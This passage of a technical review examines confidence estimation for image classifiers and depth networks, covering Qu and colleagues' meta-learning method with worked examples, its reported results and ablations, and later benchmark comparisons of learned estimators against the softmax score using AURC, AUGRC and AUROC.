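Here $r = 83.9/16.1 = 5.21$. With an AUROC of 73.68%, the denominator is $5.21 \times 0.2632 + 0.5 = 1.87$, and AUPR-Error must be at least about 24%.

| Loss | AUROC | Lowest possible AUPR-Error | Reported AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 51.62% | 14.7% | 15.80% |
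| Focal loss | 52.38% | 14.9% | 15.31% |
| TCP | 60.14% | 17.2% | 12.96% |
| Steep slope | 73.68% | 23.7% | 10.26% |

The AUROC and AUPR-Error reported for the steep slope loss on ImageNet therefore cannot both describe the same ranking, if both measures have their usual definitions. The same is true of the figures for TCP. The pairs for the log loss and focal loss are possible, as are all those that Luo and colleagues report for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell which of the two ImageNet figures is wrong. The steep slope loss scores 93.0% on a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve with correct answers counted as positives. A random ranking would score about 83.9%, so the steep slope loss ranks answers better than chance on this measure, as it does on AUROC.

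## Qu et al. 2022: training the judge on changing conditions

By 2021, confidence estimators had two known weaknesses. They had few of the classifier's errors to learn from, and they trained only on images like those in the training set. In *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that both weaknesses arise because the estimator learns something that holds only for the mix of cases in its training data. An estimator trained on 99 correct predictions for every error can lower its loss by accepting nearly everything, and one trained only on daylight photographs can lower its loss by using cues that fail at night. Qu and colleagues therefore keep changing the share of errors and the kind of image during training.

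Adding more errors of the same kind to a test set doesn't change AUROC on average, while testing on a new kind of image can change it a lot. Training on varied shares of errors can therefore raise AUROC only if it helps the estimator recognise errors.

For image classification, Qu and colleagues report AUROC, FPR-95 and two areas under precision-recall curves, all of which depend only on the order of the scores. They do not report ECE, so their results do not show that the method improves calibration. They also do not report AURC, and FPR-95 is their closest test of a rule for abstaining.

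### A trial step before every real one

The method comes from meta-learning, or "learning to learn", in which training takes account of how a network will perform after further learning. MAML, a well-known example, searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task from a few examples. *Learning to Generalize* (2017) adapted the idea in a method called MLDG, for new conditions of which there are no examples. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) names this lack of examples as the main difference between the two settings.

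Qu and colleagues apply the same kind of training to a confidence estimator. The classifier stays fixed, and each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw two batches from the training data that differ in a deliberate way. One is the virtual training set and the other the virtual test set.
2. Compute the estimator's loss on the virtual training set, and take one ordinary training step with a copy of its weights.
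3. Compute the loss of this copy on the virtual test set.
4. Discard the copy, and change the original weights so as to lower the sum of the two losses.

Write $w$ for the estimator's weights and $\alpha$ for the size of the trial step, known as the inner learning rate. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The copy has the weights $w' = w - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)$, and training minimises

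$$L_{\text{train}}(w) + L_{\text{test}}\bigl(w - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)\bigr)$$

The real update then subtracts the gradient of this whole expression, multiplied by a second learning rate $\beta$.

We can work through one iteration by hand with a single weight $x$. Let $L_{\text{train}} = (x-1)^2$ and $L_{\text{test}} = (x-3)^2$, and start from $x = 0$ with an inner rate of 0.1. The gradient of the training loss is $2(0-1) = -2$, so the trial step gives $x' = 0 - 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.2$. The slope of the test loss there is $2(0.2-3) = -5.6$. Since $x' = x - 0.2(x-1) = 0.8x + 0.2$, moving $x$ by one unit moves $x'$ by 0.8. The test loss therefore contributes $0.8 \times (-5.6) = -4.48$, and the total gradient is $-2 - 4.48 = -6.48$.

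Joint training, the simpler alternative, adds the two losses at the current weights without taking a trial step. Its gradient is $-2 - 6 = -8$. Both methods increase $x$, and with one weight they end up at nearly the same value, 1.98 with the trial step and 2 without it. The difference matters more when a network has many weights and the two losses push some of them in opposite directions.

Qu, Li and colleagues, in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation (Supplementary)*, explain the effect with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the test loss near $w$ by a straight-line approximation:

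$$L_{\text{test}}\bigl(w - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w)\bigr) \approx L_{\text{test}}(w) - \alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{test}}(w)$$

The objective is then approximately

$$L_{\text{train}}(w) + L_{\text{test}}(w) - \alpha\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(w) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{test}}(w)$$

In the example this gives $1 + 9 - 0.1 \times (-2)(-6) = 8.8$, close to the exact value of 8.84. The first two terms are the objective of joint training. The last term subtracts a multiple of the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. Training therefore favours weights at which a step that lowers the loss on one set also lowers it on the other.

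Suppose an estimator has one weight for blur, which is associated with errors in both sets, and one for blue backgrounds, which are associated with errors only in the virtual training set. If the training gradient is $(-2, -2)$ and the test gradient is $(-2, 2)$, their dot product is $4 - 4 = 0$. At other weights, where small changes to the background weight affect neither loss, both gradients might be $(-2, 0)$, with a dot product of 4. If the training and test losses are the same at both sets of weights, the method prefers the second set.

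A dot product also grows when the gradients get longer, even if their directions are no closer. *Learning to Generalize* therefore proposes a variant that divides by the gradients' lengths, so that the result depends only on the angle between them. Qu and colleagues use the plain dot product.

The extra term is multiplied by $\alpha$, so the method approaches joint training as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Qu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 for depth estimation, 0.0001 for MNIST and 0.00001 for CIFAR-10. These rates alone do not show how much the trial step matters, because a network has many weights and the dot product can be large. But the trial step on CIFAR-10 is very small, so the method may differ little from joint training there.

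The trial step adds computation to training, because the exact gradient must account for how the copy's weights depend on the originals. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (2026), which uses MLDG to detect faked speech, describes a version that ignores this dependence and so needs less computation. In the example, the test loss would contribute $-5.6$ to the gradient instead of $-4.48$, for a total of $-7.6$. Qu and colleagues use the exact gradient. Their finished estimator has the same structure as before, so scoring an image takes no extra computation.

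### How the two sets come to differ

At the start of each pass through the training data, Qu and colleagues split the data at random into two halves. Odd-numbered iterations use batches from one half that differ in their share of errors, while even-numbered iterations use batches from the other half that differ in the kinds of image they contain.

For the odd iterations, they put 60% of the half into a pool for virtual training and 40% into a pool for virtual testing. They draw the virtual training batch at random, so it has roughly the natural share of errors. For the virtual test batch, they first pick a random percentage between 0 and 100, then choose images so that the classifier is right on about that percentage of them. The share of errors in a virtual test batch can therefore range from almost none to almost all.

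On average, therefore, half the images in a virtual test batch are misclassified, even if the classifier is nearly always right. The method reuses the classifier's existing errors rather than creating new ones. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 50,000 training images wrong. Half the data contains about 250 of these errors, and the pool for virtual testing contains about 100. A batch of 100 images with no correct predictions would use all the errors in that pool. Because the pools change with each pass, all 500 errors are eventually used, and the estimator trains on each of them more often than it otherwise would.

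For the even iterations, Qu and colleagues need groups of images that look different, although a single dataset has no labels for such groups. They run each image through the confidence estimator and record how strongly each convolutional filter responds across the picture. For a filter $c$ whose responses $a_c(h,v)$ form a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, they compute the mean and the standard deviation:

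$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,v} a_c(h,v), \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,v}\bigl(a_c(h,v) - \mu_c\bigr)^2}$$

These two numbers record how strong and how varied a filter's response is, but not where in the image it responds. Earlier research had found that such statistics capture an image's style surprisingly well for such a short summary. Qu and colleagues join the numbers for all filters in all convolutional layers into one list per image, then group the lists into six clusters with K-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of six centres, moves each centre to the average of the lists assigned to it, and repeats. One cluster, chosen at random, supplies the virtual training batches for the whole pass, and each virtual test batch comes from one of the other five.

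The clusters can differ only in ways that the training images differ. If the training set has no photographs taken in fog, no cluster will contain any. Qu and colleagues say the virtual training and test sets only have to differ enough that a cue specific to one fails on the other. They don't claim that the virtual test set resembles future images.

*Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) had already combined grouping with trial steps, using MLDG with groups assigned to the training data, for systems that detect attempts to fool face recognition. Qu and colleagues applied this combination to confidence estimation and added the random shares of errors.

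Those random shares could make calibration worse. An estimator trained with the log loss on batches in which half the predictions are errors should output 0.5 for a kind of image that is equally common among errors and correct predictions. If the classifier is normally right 99% of the time, it is also right on 99% of these images, so 0.5 is far too low. Qu and colleagues' mix is less extreme because the virtual training batches keep the natural share of errors, but it also pushes scores down. A developer who wants to read the score as a probability would have to recalibrate it on ordinary held-out images.

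### Classification results

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Qu and colleagues added their training method to ConfidNet, the estimator that learns to predict TCP. On ImageNet, they added it to the estimator trained with the steep slope loss. The table gives FPR-95 as a percentage and as a number of images, which is calculated from the classifier's accuracy.

| Images | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR-95 before | FPR-95 after | Errors accepted |
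|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 98.91% | 3.33% | 2.22% | 3, then 2, of 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.12% | 92.26% | 44.94% | 44.69% | 351, then 349, of 781 |
| ImageNet | 73.68% | 78.60% | 80.48% | 76.70% | about 6,480, then 6,170, of 8,050 |

With a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions, the judge catches one more error on MNIST and two more on CIFAR-10 after the new training. The steep slope loss had already reached the same FPR-95 on both datasets without meta-learning.

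The gains in AUROC are just as small. On MNIST, the classifier makes 90 errors and 9,910 correct predictions, which form 891,900 error-correct pairs, so a gain of 0.09 points puts about 800 more pairs in the right order. A single error dropping below 800 more correct predictions would produce the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, the gain corresponds to each error moving down about 13 places among 9,219 correct predictions.

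Qu and colleagues report one score for each method, with no spread over repeated runs. Corbière and colleagues had trained ConfidNet five times on each dataset, and its AUROC varied by 0.07 points on MNIST and 0.34 on CIFAR-10, while its FPR-95 varied by 1.14 and 1.58 points. The gain on MNIST is therefore about the size of the variation between runs, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is well within it. This comparison may be slightly too harsh, because the softmax score also varied over the five runs, which suggests that the classifier itself was different each time. Two estimators for one fixed classifier might vary less. Even so, one score per method is too little evidence that either gain would appear again.

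The results on MNIST provide some evidence that the method uses extra errors more effectively than the obvious alternatives. Qu and colleagues also trained ConfidNet with more weight on errors, and with errors repeated until they were as common as correct predictions. AUPR-Error fell from 45.9% to 31.7% with the weights and to 33.6% with the repetition, both below the plain softmax score's 35.1%. With meta-learning it rose to 47.1%, even though errors also make up half of an average virtual test batch. On CIFAR-10, all the variants were within one percentage point of one another.

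Qu and colleagues also tested the two kinds of batch separately. They cite AUPR-Error as evidence that varying the share of errors helps specifically with detecting errors. On MNIST, varying only the share of errors gave a score of 46.7%, and varying only the kind of image gave 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 50.27% and 50.26%, too close to distinguish the two.

The ImageNet result is much stronger. Luo and colleagues measured a spread of 0.27 points over three runs of the steep slope estimator. The gain of 4.9 points is about 18 times as large, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it, even with a single new run. The cause of the gain is less clear. Luo and colleagues trained their estimator for only one pass through the data, and Qu and colleagues do not state how long they trained theirs. They also do not explain how they formed clusters on ImageNet, where the estimator was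 a Vision Transformer. Their recipe uses the statistics of convolutional layers, and a Vision Transformer has no such layers beyond the step that turns image patches into lists of numbers.

The ImageNet comparison includes only the steep slope loss, so it doesn't show whether the improved estimator beats the plain softmax score. The results also have the same inconsistency between AUROC and AUPR-Error as before. An AUROC of 78.60% requires an AUPR-Error of at least 27.5%, but the reported value is 10.33%.

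The most surprising gap is that Qu and colleagues tested all three classifiers on images from the same source as the training data, although their method is meant to cope with unfamiliar images. They note that some shift exists even within a dataset. But Luo and colleagues had already tested the steep slope loss on blurred ImageNet photographs, and on ones a program had repainted in other styles, where its AUROC was 67.7%. The same tests would have shown whether meta-learning helps a confidence estimator when images change.

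### Depth estimation

Qu and colleagues did test on unfamiliar images in another task, monocular depth estimation, in which a network estimates the distance to every point in a scene from a single photograph. They started from *SLURP* (2021), which trains a second network to judge a fixed depth network. The second network receives the photograph and the estimated distances, and learns with the log loss. A pixel counts as correct if its estimated distance is within 25% of the true one.

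Distances can be wrong by a little or a lot, so the main measure takes the size of the errors into account. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced it as the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). The calculation removes the least trusted pixels step by step and measures the average error on the rest. It then does the same with a perfect ranking, which removes the pixels with the largest true errors first. *MUAD* (2022), a driving benchmark, removes 1% of the pixels at each step. If $t$ is the share of pixels kept, $E_s(t)$ the error with the estimator's ranking and $E_o(t)$ the error with the perfect one, then, in the form used by *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026),

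$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \bigl(E_s(t) - E_o(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

An AUSE of zero means a perfect ranking. In AUSE-RMSE, the error is the square root of the average squared error of the remaining pixels. Take four pixels with errors of 0, 0, 2 and 4 metres. A perfect ranking removes the pixel with the 4-metre error first, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{4/3} = 1.15$. An estimator that removes the pixel with the 2-metre error first leaves $\sqrt{16/3} = 2.31$. If it removes the pixel with the 4-metre error next, its curve matches the perfect one at every other step, and AUSE is about $1.15/4 = 0.29$.

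*Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) points out that AUSE also grows with the size of the errors, so it reflects the depth network's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking. This makes it a fair measure for comparing two estimators for one depth network on the same photographs, but a poor one for comparing different sets of photographs. Qu and colleagues' classification tables also have columns headed "AUSE", but these contain areas under precision-recall curves.

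Qu et al. used two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. They first trained the estimator on KITTI and tested it on both. They then trained it further on Cityscapes and tested it on ordinary Cityscapes photographs and on versions with fog or rain at three levels of severity.

| Training data | Test data | AUSE-RMSE, SLURP | AUSE-RMSE, with meta-learning | AUROC, SLURP | AUROC, with meta-learning |
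|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 1.68 | 1.65 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| KITTI | Cityscapes | 9.48 | 8.26 | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 3.05 | 0.60 | 84.9% | 93.3% |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, heaviest fog | 3.41 | 0.93 | 80.1% | 93.8% |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, heaviest rain | 3.08 | 1.08 | 85.7% | 90.9% |

Meta-learning reduced AUSE-RMSE on Cityscapes by 80%, a far larger effect than any in the classification results. A deep ensemble scored 3.03, about the same as SLURP and much worse than the meta-learned result.

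The second row is the hardest test of the paper's claim, because the estimator had never seen Cityscapes. Without meta-learning, SLURP's ranking there was worse than chance. Meta-learning raised its AUROC by 20 points to 60.1%, which is still a weak basis for deciding which distances to trust. AUSE-RMSE fell by only 13%.

The largest gain, in the third row, came on photographs from the same collection as the latest training data, so better handling of unfamiliar images does not readily explain it. A shortage of errors in the training data might explain it, since only 0.2% of the labels in the KITTI training set are errors. But then the first row should also show a clear gain, yet AUSE-RMSE on KITTI fell by less than 2%. Perhaps there was little left to gain on KITTI, where four methods all scored between 1.65 and 1.76. Unexpectedly, AUROC with meta-learning was also slightly higher in the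 heaviest fog than in clear weather. These results come from single runs. The gains are too large to dismiss as noise, but the pattern across the rows has no obvious explanation.

### Which part of the method matters

Qu and colleagues ran most of their checks only on depth estimation, using the estimator trained on Cityscapes. Two of these checks each remove one part of the method. The first draws the two virtual sets at random instead of making them differ on purpose. The second keeps the differing sets but replaces the trial step with joint training.

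| Training | AUSE with relative errors, Cityscapes | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUSE-RMSE, heaviest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP alone | 6.55 | 84.9% | 3.41 |
| Trial step, random sets | 6.12 | 85.2% | 3.23 |
| Joint training, different sets | 5.11 | 86.7% | 2.63 |
| Trial step, different sets | 0.62 | 93.3% | 0.93 |

The first column of numbers divides each error by the true distance. On that measure, the trial step with random sets gave 7% of the full improvement, and joint training on different sets gave 24%. On AUSE-RMSE, random sets lowered the Cityscapes score only from 3.05 to 2.88, while the full method lowered it to 0.60. The large gain appeared only when Qu and colleagues combined the trial step with different sets.

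Joint training used the same error-rich batches as the full method, so a larger supply of errors alone cannot explain the gain. Giving errors more weight did not reproduce the gain either. When each error was counted 5, 10, 20 or 40 times, AUSE-RMSE was between 2.59 and 2.89, and it was slightly worse at 40 than at 20. Meta-learning that varied only the share of errors did better, at 1.33.

The result for joint training is hard to explain given how small the trial step is. By the Taylor expansion, the two methods differ by 0.0005 times the dot product of the gradients. For this term to reduce AUSE from 5.11 to 0.62, the dot product would have to be large or its effect build up over many updates. Qu and colleagues don't report measurements of the gradients during training, which would have helped settle this.

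The other settings mattered less. AUSE-RMSE was 1.03 with two clusters, 0.63 with four, and 0.60 with six or eight. Putting 50% or 70% of the images in the virtual training pool, instead of 60%, gave 0.71 and 0.69. All of these are far better than SLURP's 3.05, so the gain does not depend on one particular setting. None of these checks used MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so there is no direct evidence that the trial step contributed to the classification results.

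### Extension and later use

*Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Foo and colleagues, 2023) is a longer journal version of the paper. It changes the real update so that training ends in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. This is meant to make the estimator's performance also drop less when the images change a little. The journal version also adds tests on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel.

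No independent group appears to have replicated the ImageNet or depth-estimation results, where replication matters most. Qu and colleagues released code only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the gains were smallest.

Researchers still use the underlying objective in other fields. In speech deepfake detection, *DGS-MLDG* (2026) reports that the gradients from the virtual training and test sets often conflict, which slows or prevents convergence. It adjusts the gradients before combining them. The same problem could affect confidence estimators, since Qu and colleagues build their two sets to differ.

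## Re-tests against the plain softmax score, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, researchers had reported gains over the softmax score on small images, but the two ImageNet tests of learned estimators did not include that score. Jaeger and colleagues then compared confidence scores from several lines of research in a single test.

### Four fields with one goal

Jaeger and colleagues found four groups of researchers all trying to detect classifiers' errors. Each group had its own test, which left out methods or errors that mattered to the others.

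| Field | Usual test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | AUROC for the classifier's errors | A method's effect on the classifier's accuracy |
| Selective classification | Error rate at a chosen coverage | Shifted images, in most studies |
| Uncertainty quantification | Log loss or Brier score | Scores that are not class probabilities |
| Out-of-distribution detection | AUROC for images from outside the training classes | The classifier's errors on familiar classes |

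Because of these divisions, nobody had compared ConfidNet with Deep Gamblers or with a 2018 method by DeVries and Taylor that adds a confidence output to the classifier, although all three work in similar ways.

The last row of the table implies that a test of out-of-distribution detection can penalize a good confidence score. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs calls an ordinary photograph of a cat a dog. A good confidence score for that answer would be low, but the test counts a low score as a mistake because the photograph shows a class the classifier was trained on.

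### A better AUROC from a worse classifier

Misclassification detection has a different problem. Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets only one wrong, the one with the eighth-highest confidence score. A developer then retrains the classifier with a new loss. The scores stay the same, but the classifier now also gets the ninth and tenth images wrong.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
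| Before | 90% | 78% | 0.034 |
| After | 70% | 100% | 0.065 |

Before the change, the error scored below seven of the nine correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 7/9. The two correct answers that scored below it are now errors too, so every remaining correct answer scores above every error and AUROC rises to 1. Yet a user who accepted all ten answers would get three errors instead of one. AURC nearly doubles because it counts the added errors, which is why Jaeger and colleagues made it their main measure.

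### The common test

They used six datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), microscope images of lymph-node tissue (CAMELYON), and ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad groups (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, they included three kinds of shift:

- Corruption, with 15 types of damage such as blur at five levels of severity.
- New varieties of a known class, such as a breed missing from the training set, or known classes in a new setting, such as tissue from another hospital.
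- New classes, for which the classifier has no right answer to give. Some are close to the training classes and others come from an unrelated dataset.

The tests on new classes counted every unfamiliar image as an error and left the classifier's errors on familiar images out of the ranking, so a method no longer lost points for giving those errors low scores.

They compared the softmax score with ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, the method of DeVries and Taylor, and several scores computed directly from the classifier's outputs, including the largest logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax score unchanged, so softmax discards some information about the size of the logits that might help with unfamiliar objects. They also averaged softmax outputs over 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes. For most tests they used convolutional networks and averaged five training runs. They repeated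 some tests with a Vision Transformer (ViT), for which they added the Mahalanobis distance, a score that measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class.

### Softmax and ConfidNet side by side

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. Jaeger and colleagues count both the plain softmax score and its average over dropout passes as baselines. At least one of the two was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

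| Test images | Softmax score | Softmax averaged over dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 175 | 173 | 176 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| iWildCam, new setting | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 |
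| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CAMELYON, new setting | 143 | 151 | 132 |

Over all 23 tests, including those with new classes, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than the plain softmax score in ten, a higher one in twelve and the same one in the last. On ordinary tissue images it halved AURC, and its AUROC was 95.6%, compared with 89.2% for the softmax score. On the wildlife photographs its AUROC was only 70.8%, while the softmax score had 89.1%. Short training alone does not explain this failure. ConfidNet trained for only eight passes through the wildlife photographs, compared with 220 on CIFAR-10, but it trained for just four on the tissue images, where it did best.

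The CIFAR-100 row compares scores from different classifiers, because Jaeger and colleagues chose separately for each score whether to train with dropout. They trained without it for the softmax score, reaching 75.1% accuracy, and with it for ConfidNet, reaching 73.3%. They also report the softmax score for a classifier with 73.3% accuracy. There, the softmax score had an AURC of 77.4 on the table's scale, worse than ConfidNet's 72.7, and an AUROC of 87.3%, worse than ConfidNet's 88.9%. So ConfidNet ranked the answers better at equal accuracy, but a developer would have gained more by training the classifier without dropout and keeping the softmax score.

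Dropout averaging benefits in the same way. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 94.1%, below ConfidNet's 94.2%, but it raised accuracy from 94.3% to 94.5% and had the lower AURC. It also had the lower AURC in nine of the eleven rows, but it needs 50 passes per image. With the ViT, dropout could do serious harm. On tissue from a new setting, it reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 60.5% and raised AURC from 62.5 to 304.

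### Where other scores did better

New classes were the main exception. When a CIFAR-100 classifier also received photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, AURC was 270 for the largest logit and 321 for the softmax score. For a ViT trained on some of the house-number digits and tested on the others too, AURC was 124 for the Mahalanobis distance and 147 for the softmax score. But both alternatives were worse on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, the ViT had an AURC of 14.2 with the softmax score, 21.4 with the Mahalanobis distance and 23.5 with the largest logit. The best score therefore depends on how many unfamiliar objects a developer expects.

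Training with the Deep Gamblers loss also helped, as long as the developer did not use the reserve as the confidence score. Among the convolutional networks, those trained with this loss had the lowest AURC on ordinary images from BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN when they used the softmax score averaged over dropout. On CIFAR-100, their AURC was 66.3 with that score and 89.8 with the reserve. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that such losses improve the classifier rather than the choice of which images to answer. The SYNC loss of 2026 has not clearly overturned that finding.

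Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding makes the softmax score look worse than it is. Computers usually store these scores in 32 bits, which cannot represent numbers extremely close to 1. An image whose largest logit is 18 above all the others therefore gets a score of exactly 1, the same as an image with a gap of 30, although their logits clearly separate them.

With the ViT on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the images. AUROC for the same classifier was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. On BREEDS it rose from 88.9% to 94.4%. When a new method beats a 32-bit softmax score on a confident classifier, rounding may therefore be the reason. Computing the softmax in 64 bits, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, takes almost no extra computation.

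### AURC and a few confident errors

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise AURC, the measure behind these results, for the heavy weight it gives to confident errors. If the answer with the highest score is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and is still at least 10% when the classifier has answered ten images. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

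They replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of *all* images on which the classifier answers and is wrong. In the notation used for AURC,

$$\mathrm{generalised\ risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau] = \mathrm{coverage}(\tau) \times \mathrm{risk}(\tau)$$

The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is AUGRC, and lower is better. An error now adds to the total in proportion to the number of images ranked below it, so its weight no longer shoots up near the top. With accuracy $a$, the area works out as

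$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12 (1-a)^2$$

The formula's first term measures ranking errors, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. For two images drawn at random, AUGRC is half the probability that the classifier is wrong on both, or wrong on only one and more confident about that one.

In an invented example, two classifiers each label 20 images. The first makes three errors, which rank 1st, 19th and 20th by confidence. The second makes four, which rank 10th to 13th.

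| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 67% | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| Second | 80% | 56% | 0.125 | 0.090 |

The first classifier is more accurate and ranks its answers better, yet it has the worse AURC. Its top-ranked error alone contributes 0.180 of its 0.188 AURC. Its AUGRC is $0.333 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.054$. AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, so it correctly ranks the first classifier as better.

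The same reversal happened with real images. On CIFAR-10, a Deep Gamblers classifier was more accurate than one using Monte Carlo dropout, and its reserve ranked predictions better than the dropout uncertainty score did, but its AURC was worse. Traub and colleagues traced this to a few very confident errors among 446. The images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled, so faults in the test set had worsened the classifier's AURC.

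AUGRC gives little extra weight to a confident error, even when the image is correctly labelled. Such errors matter a great deal to someone who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of answers. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a fixed threshold, and propose AUGRC for comparing methods before anyone has chosen one.

One study recalculated the earlier benchmark with 13 confidence scores. The three best scores changed on five of the six datasets, and the rankings under each measure were stable over 500 random resamples of the test images. The Deep Gamblers reserve rose from eighth to third on CIFAR-10, and softmax averaged over dropout fell from third to seventh on BREEDS.

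The comparison between ConfidNet and the plain softmax score hardly changed. On ordinary images, ConfidNet's AUGRC was again about half that of the softmax score on CAMELYON (0.0044 against 0.0081) and much higher on iWildCam (0.0820 against 0.0480). The softmax score ranked third on CIFAR-100 but only twelfth on CIFAR-10, regardless of the measure. No other score beat it consistently, but this does not mean that it is usually the best.

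### 523 ImageNet classifiers

None of these results come from the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, tested eight training algorithms at that scale, on both familiar and unfamiliar classes. The two best were ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers and MIMO, which trains a single network to produce several predictions at once.

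Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, kept the softmax score fixed and varied the classifier, using 523 trained ImageNet models from two public collections. The highest AUROC was 88.5%, from ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer. The lowest came from EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network.

One ViT could answer 47% of the images at 99% accuracy, or 80% at 95% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its most confident answers were wrong. Yet it had a better AURC than a smaller ViT that was less accurate overall but exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below half. Galil and colleagues conclude that AURC depends too much on overall accuracy to be suitable for comparing different classifiers, and they prefer AUROC or the coverage available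 at a required accuracy.

Galil and colleagues tested which training methods help by comparing pairs of models that had the same architecture and whose training differed in one feature. Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another trained network, gave the largest typical improvement in both AUROC and ECE. It helped even when the copied network was much worse on both measures, and they leave open why. Adversarial training and pretraining on a larger set of labelled photographs helped less.

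Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models, mainly those with a fitted temperature below 1. AUROC tended to fall for models with a fitted temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout consistently lowered AUROC. This conflicts with the gains Jaeger and colleagues measured on small convolutional networks, but the two studies used different networks and different ways of turning the random passes into a score.

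ViTs performed best, but only with certain training recipes. Eighteen ViTs had a higher AUROC than the 87.7% of Plex L, a larger model designed for reliable uncertainty and trained on four billion images. Two of the eighteen were small, with 36 and 22 million weights. Neither the amount of training data nor the methods of altering the images explained why some recipes worked.

Calibration and ranking were only loosely related. Across all 523 models, those with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, with a rank correlation of $-0.44$. The correlation was $-0.74$ among 33 ResNets but $+0.76$ among 28 XCiTs, a variant of the transformer, so the XCiTs that ranked best were generally the worst calibrated. Accuracy had almost no correlation with ECE across the full set, unlike in the small set of networks that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017.

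### Learned estimators against softmax on ImageNet

These figures allow a rough version of the comparison missing from the ImageNet tests of learned estimators. In Luo and colleagues' main test, which used a ViT-B/16 classifier with 83.9% accuracy, an estimator trained with the steep slope loss had an AUROC of 73.68%. Qu and colleagues raised this to 78.60% with meta-learning. The best softmax score in the larger study had an AUROC of 88.5%, about ten points higher. It ranks an error above a correct answer in under 12% of pairs, compared with 21% for the meta-learned estimator.

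Size is unlikely to account for the gap, because the two small ViTs with AUROCs above 87.7% have fewer than half as many weights as a ViT-B/16. That single best model is much larger than a ViT-B/16, so a comparison based on it alone would be unfair. Luo and colleagues used a publicly available classifier, for which they cite the original ViT paper. Galil and colleagues list that paper's training recipe among the successful ones. Jaeger and colleagues also used a ViT-B/16 and measured a softmax AUROC of 94.3% on BREEDS, but that task, sorting ImageNet photographs into 13 groups, is much easier.

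A more accurate classifier can have a higher or lower AUROC depending on its architecture, so a difference of a few points in accuracy does not imply an AUROC gap in either direction.

Together, this evidence makes it likely that the plain softmax score would beat both learned estimators on the same classifier, probably by several points. It does not establish the size of the gap or rule out that this ViT-B/16 has an unusually poor softmax ranking. Running the classifier once on the 50,000 test images, with 64-bit arithmetic to avoid ties, would settle the question.

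One possible reason for the gap is the estimator's design. It starts from the classifier's features, but its last layer computes only one weighted sum of them. The softmax score depends on a thousand such sums and on how far the largest exceeds the others. To match it, the estimator would have to learn a good substitute for that calculation from labels that mark each prediction as right or wrong.

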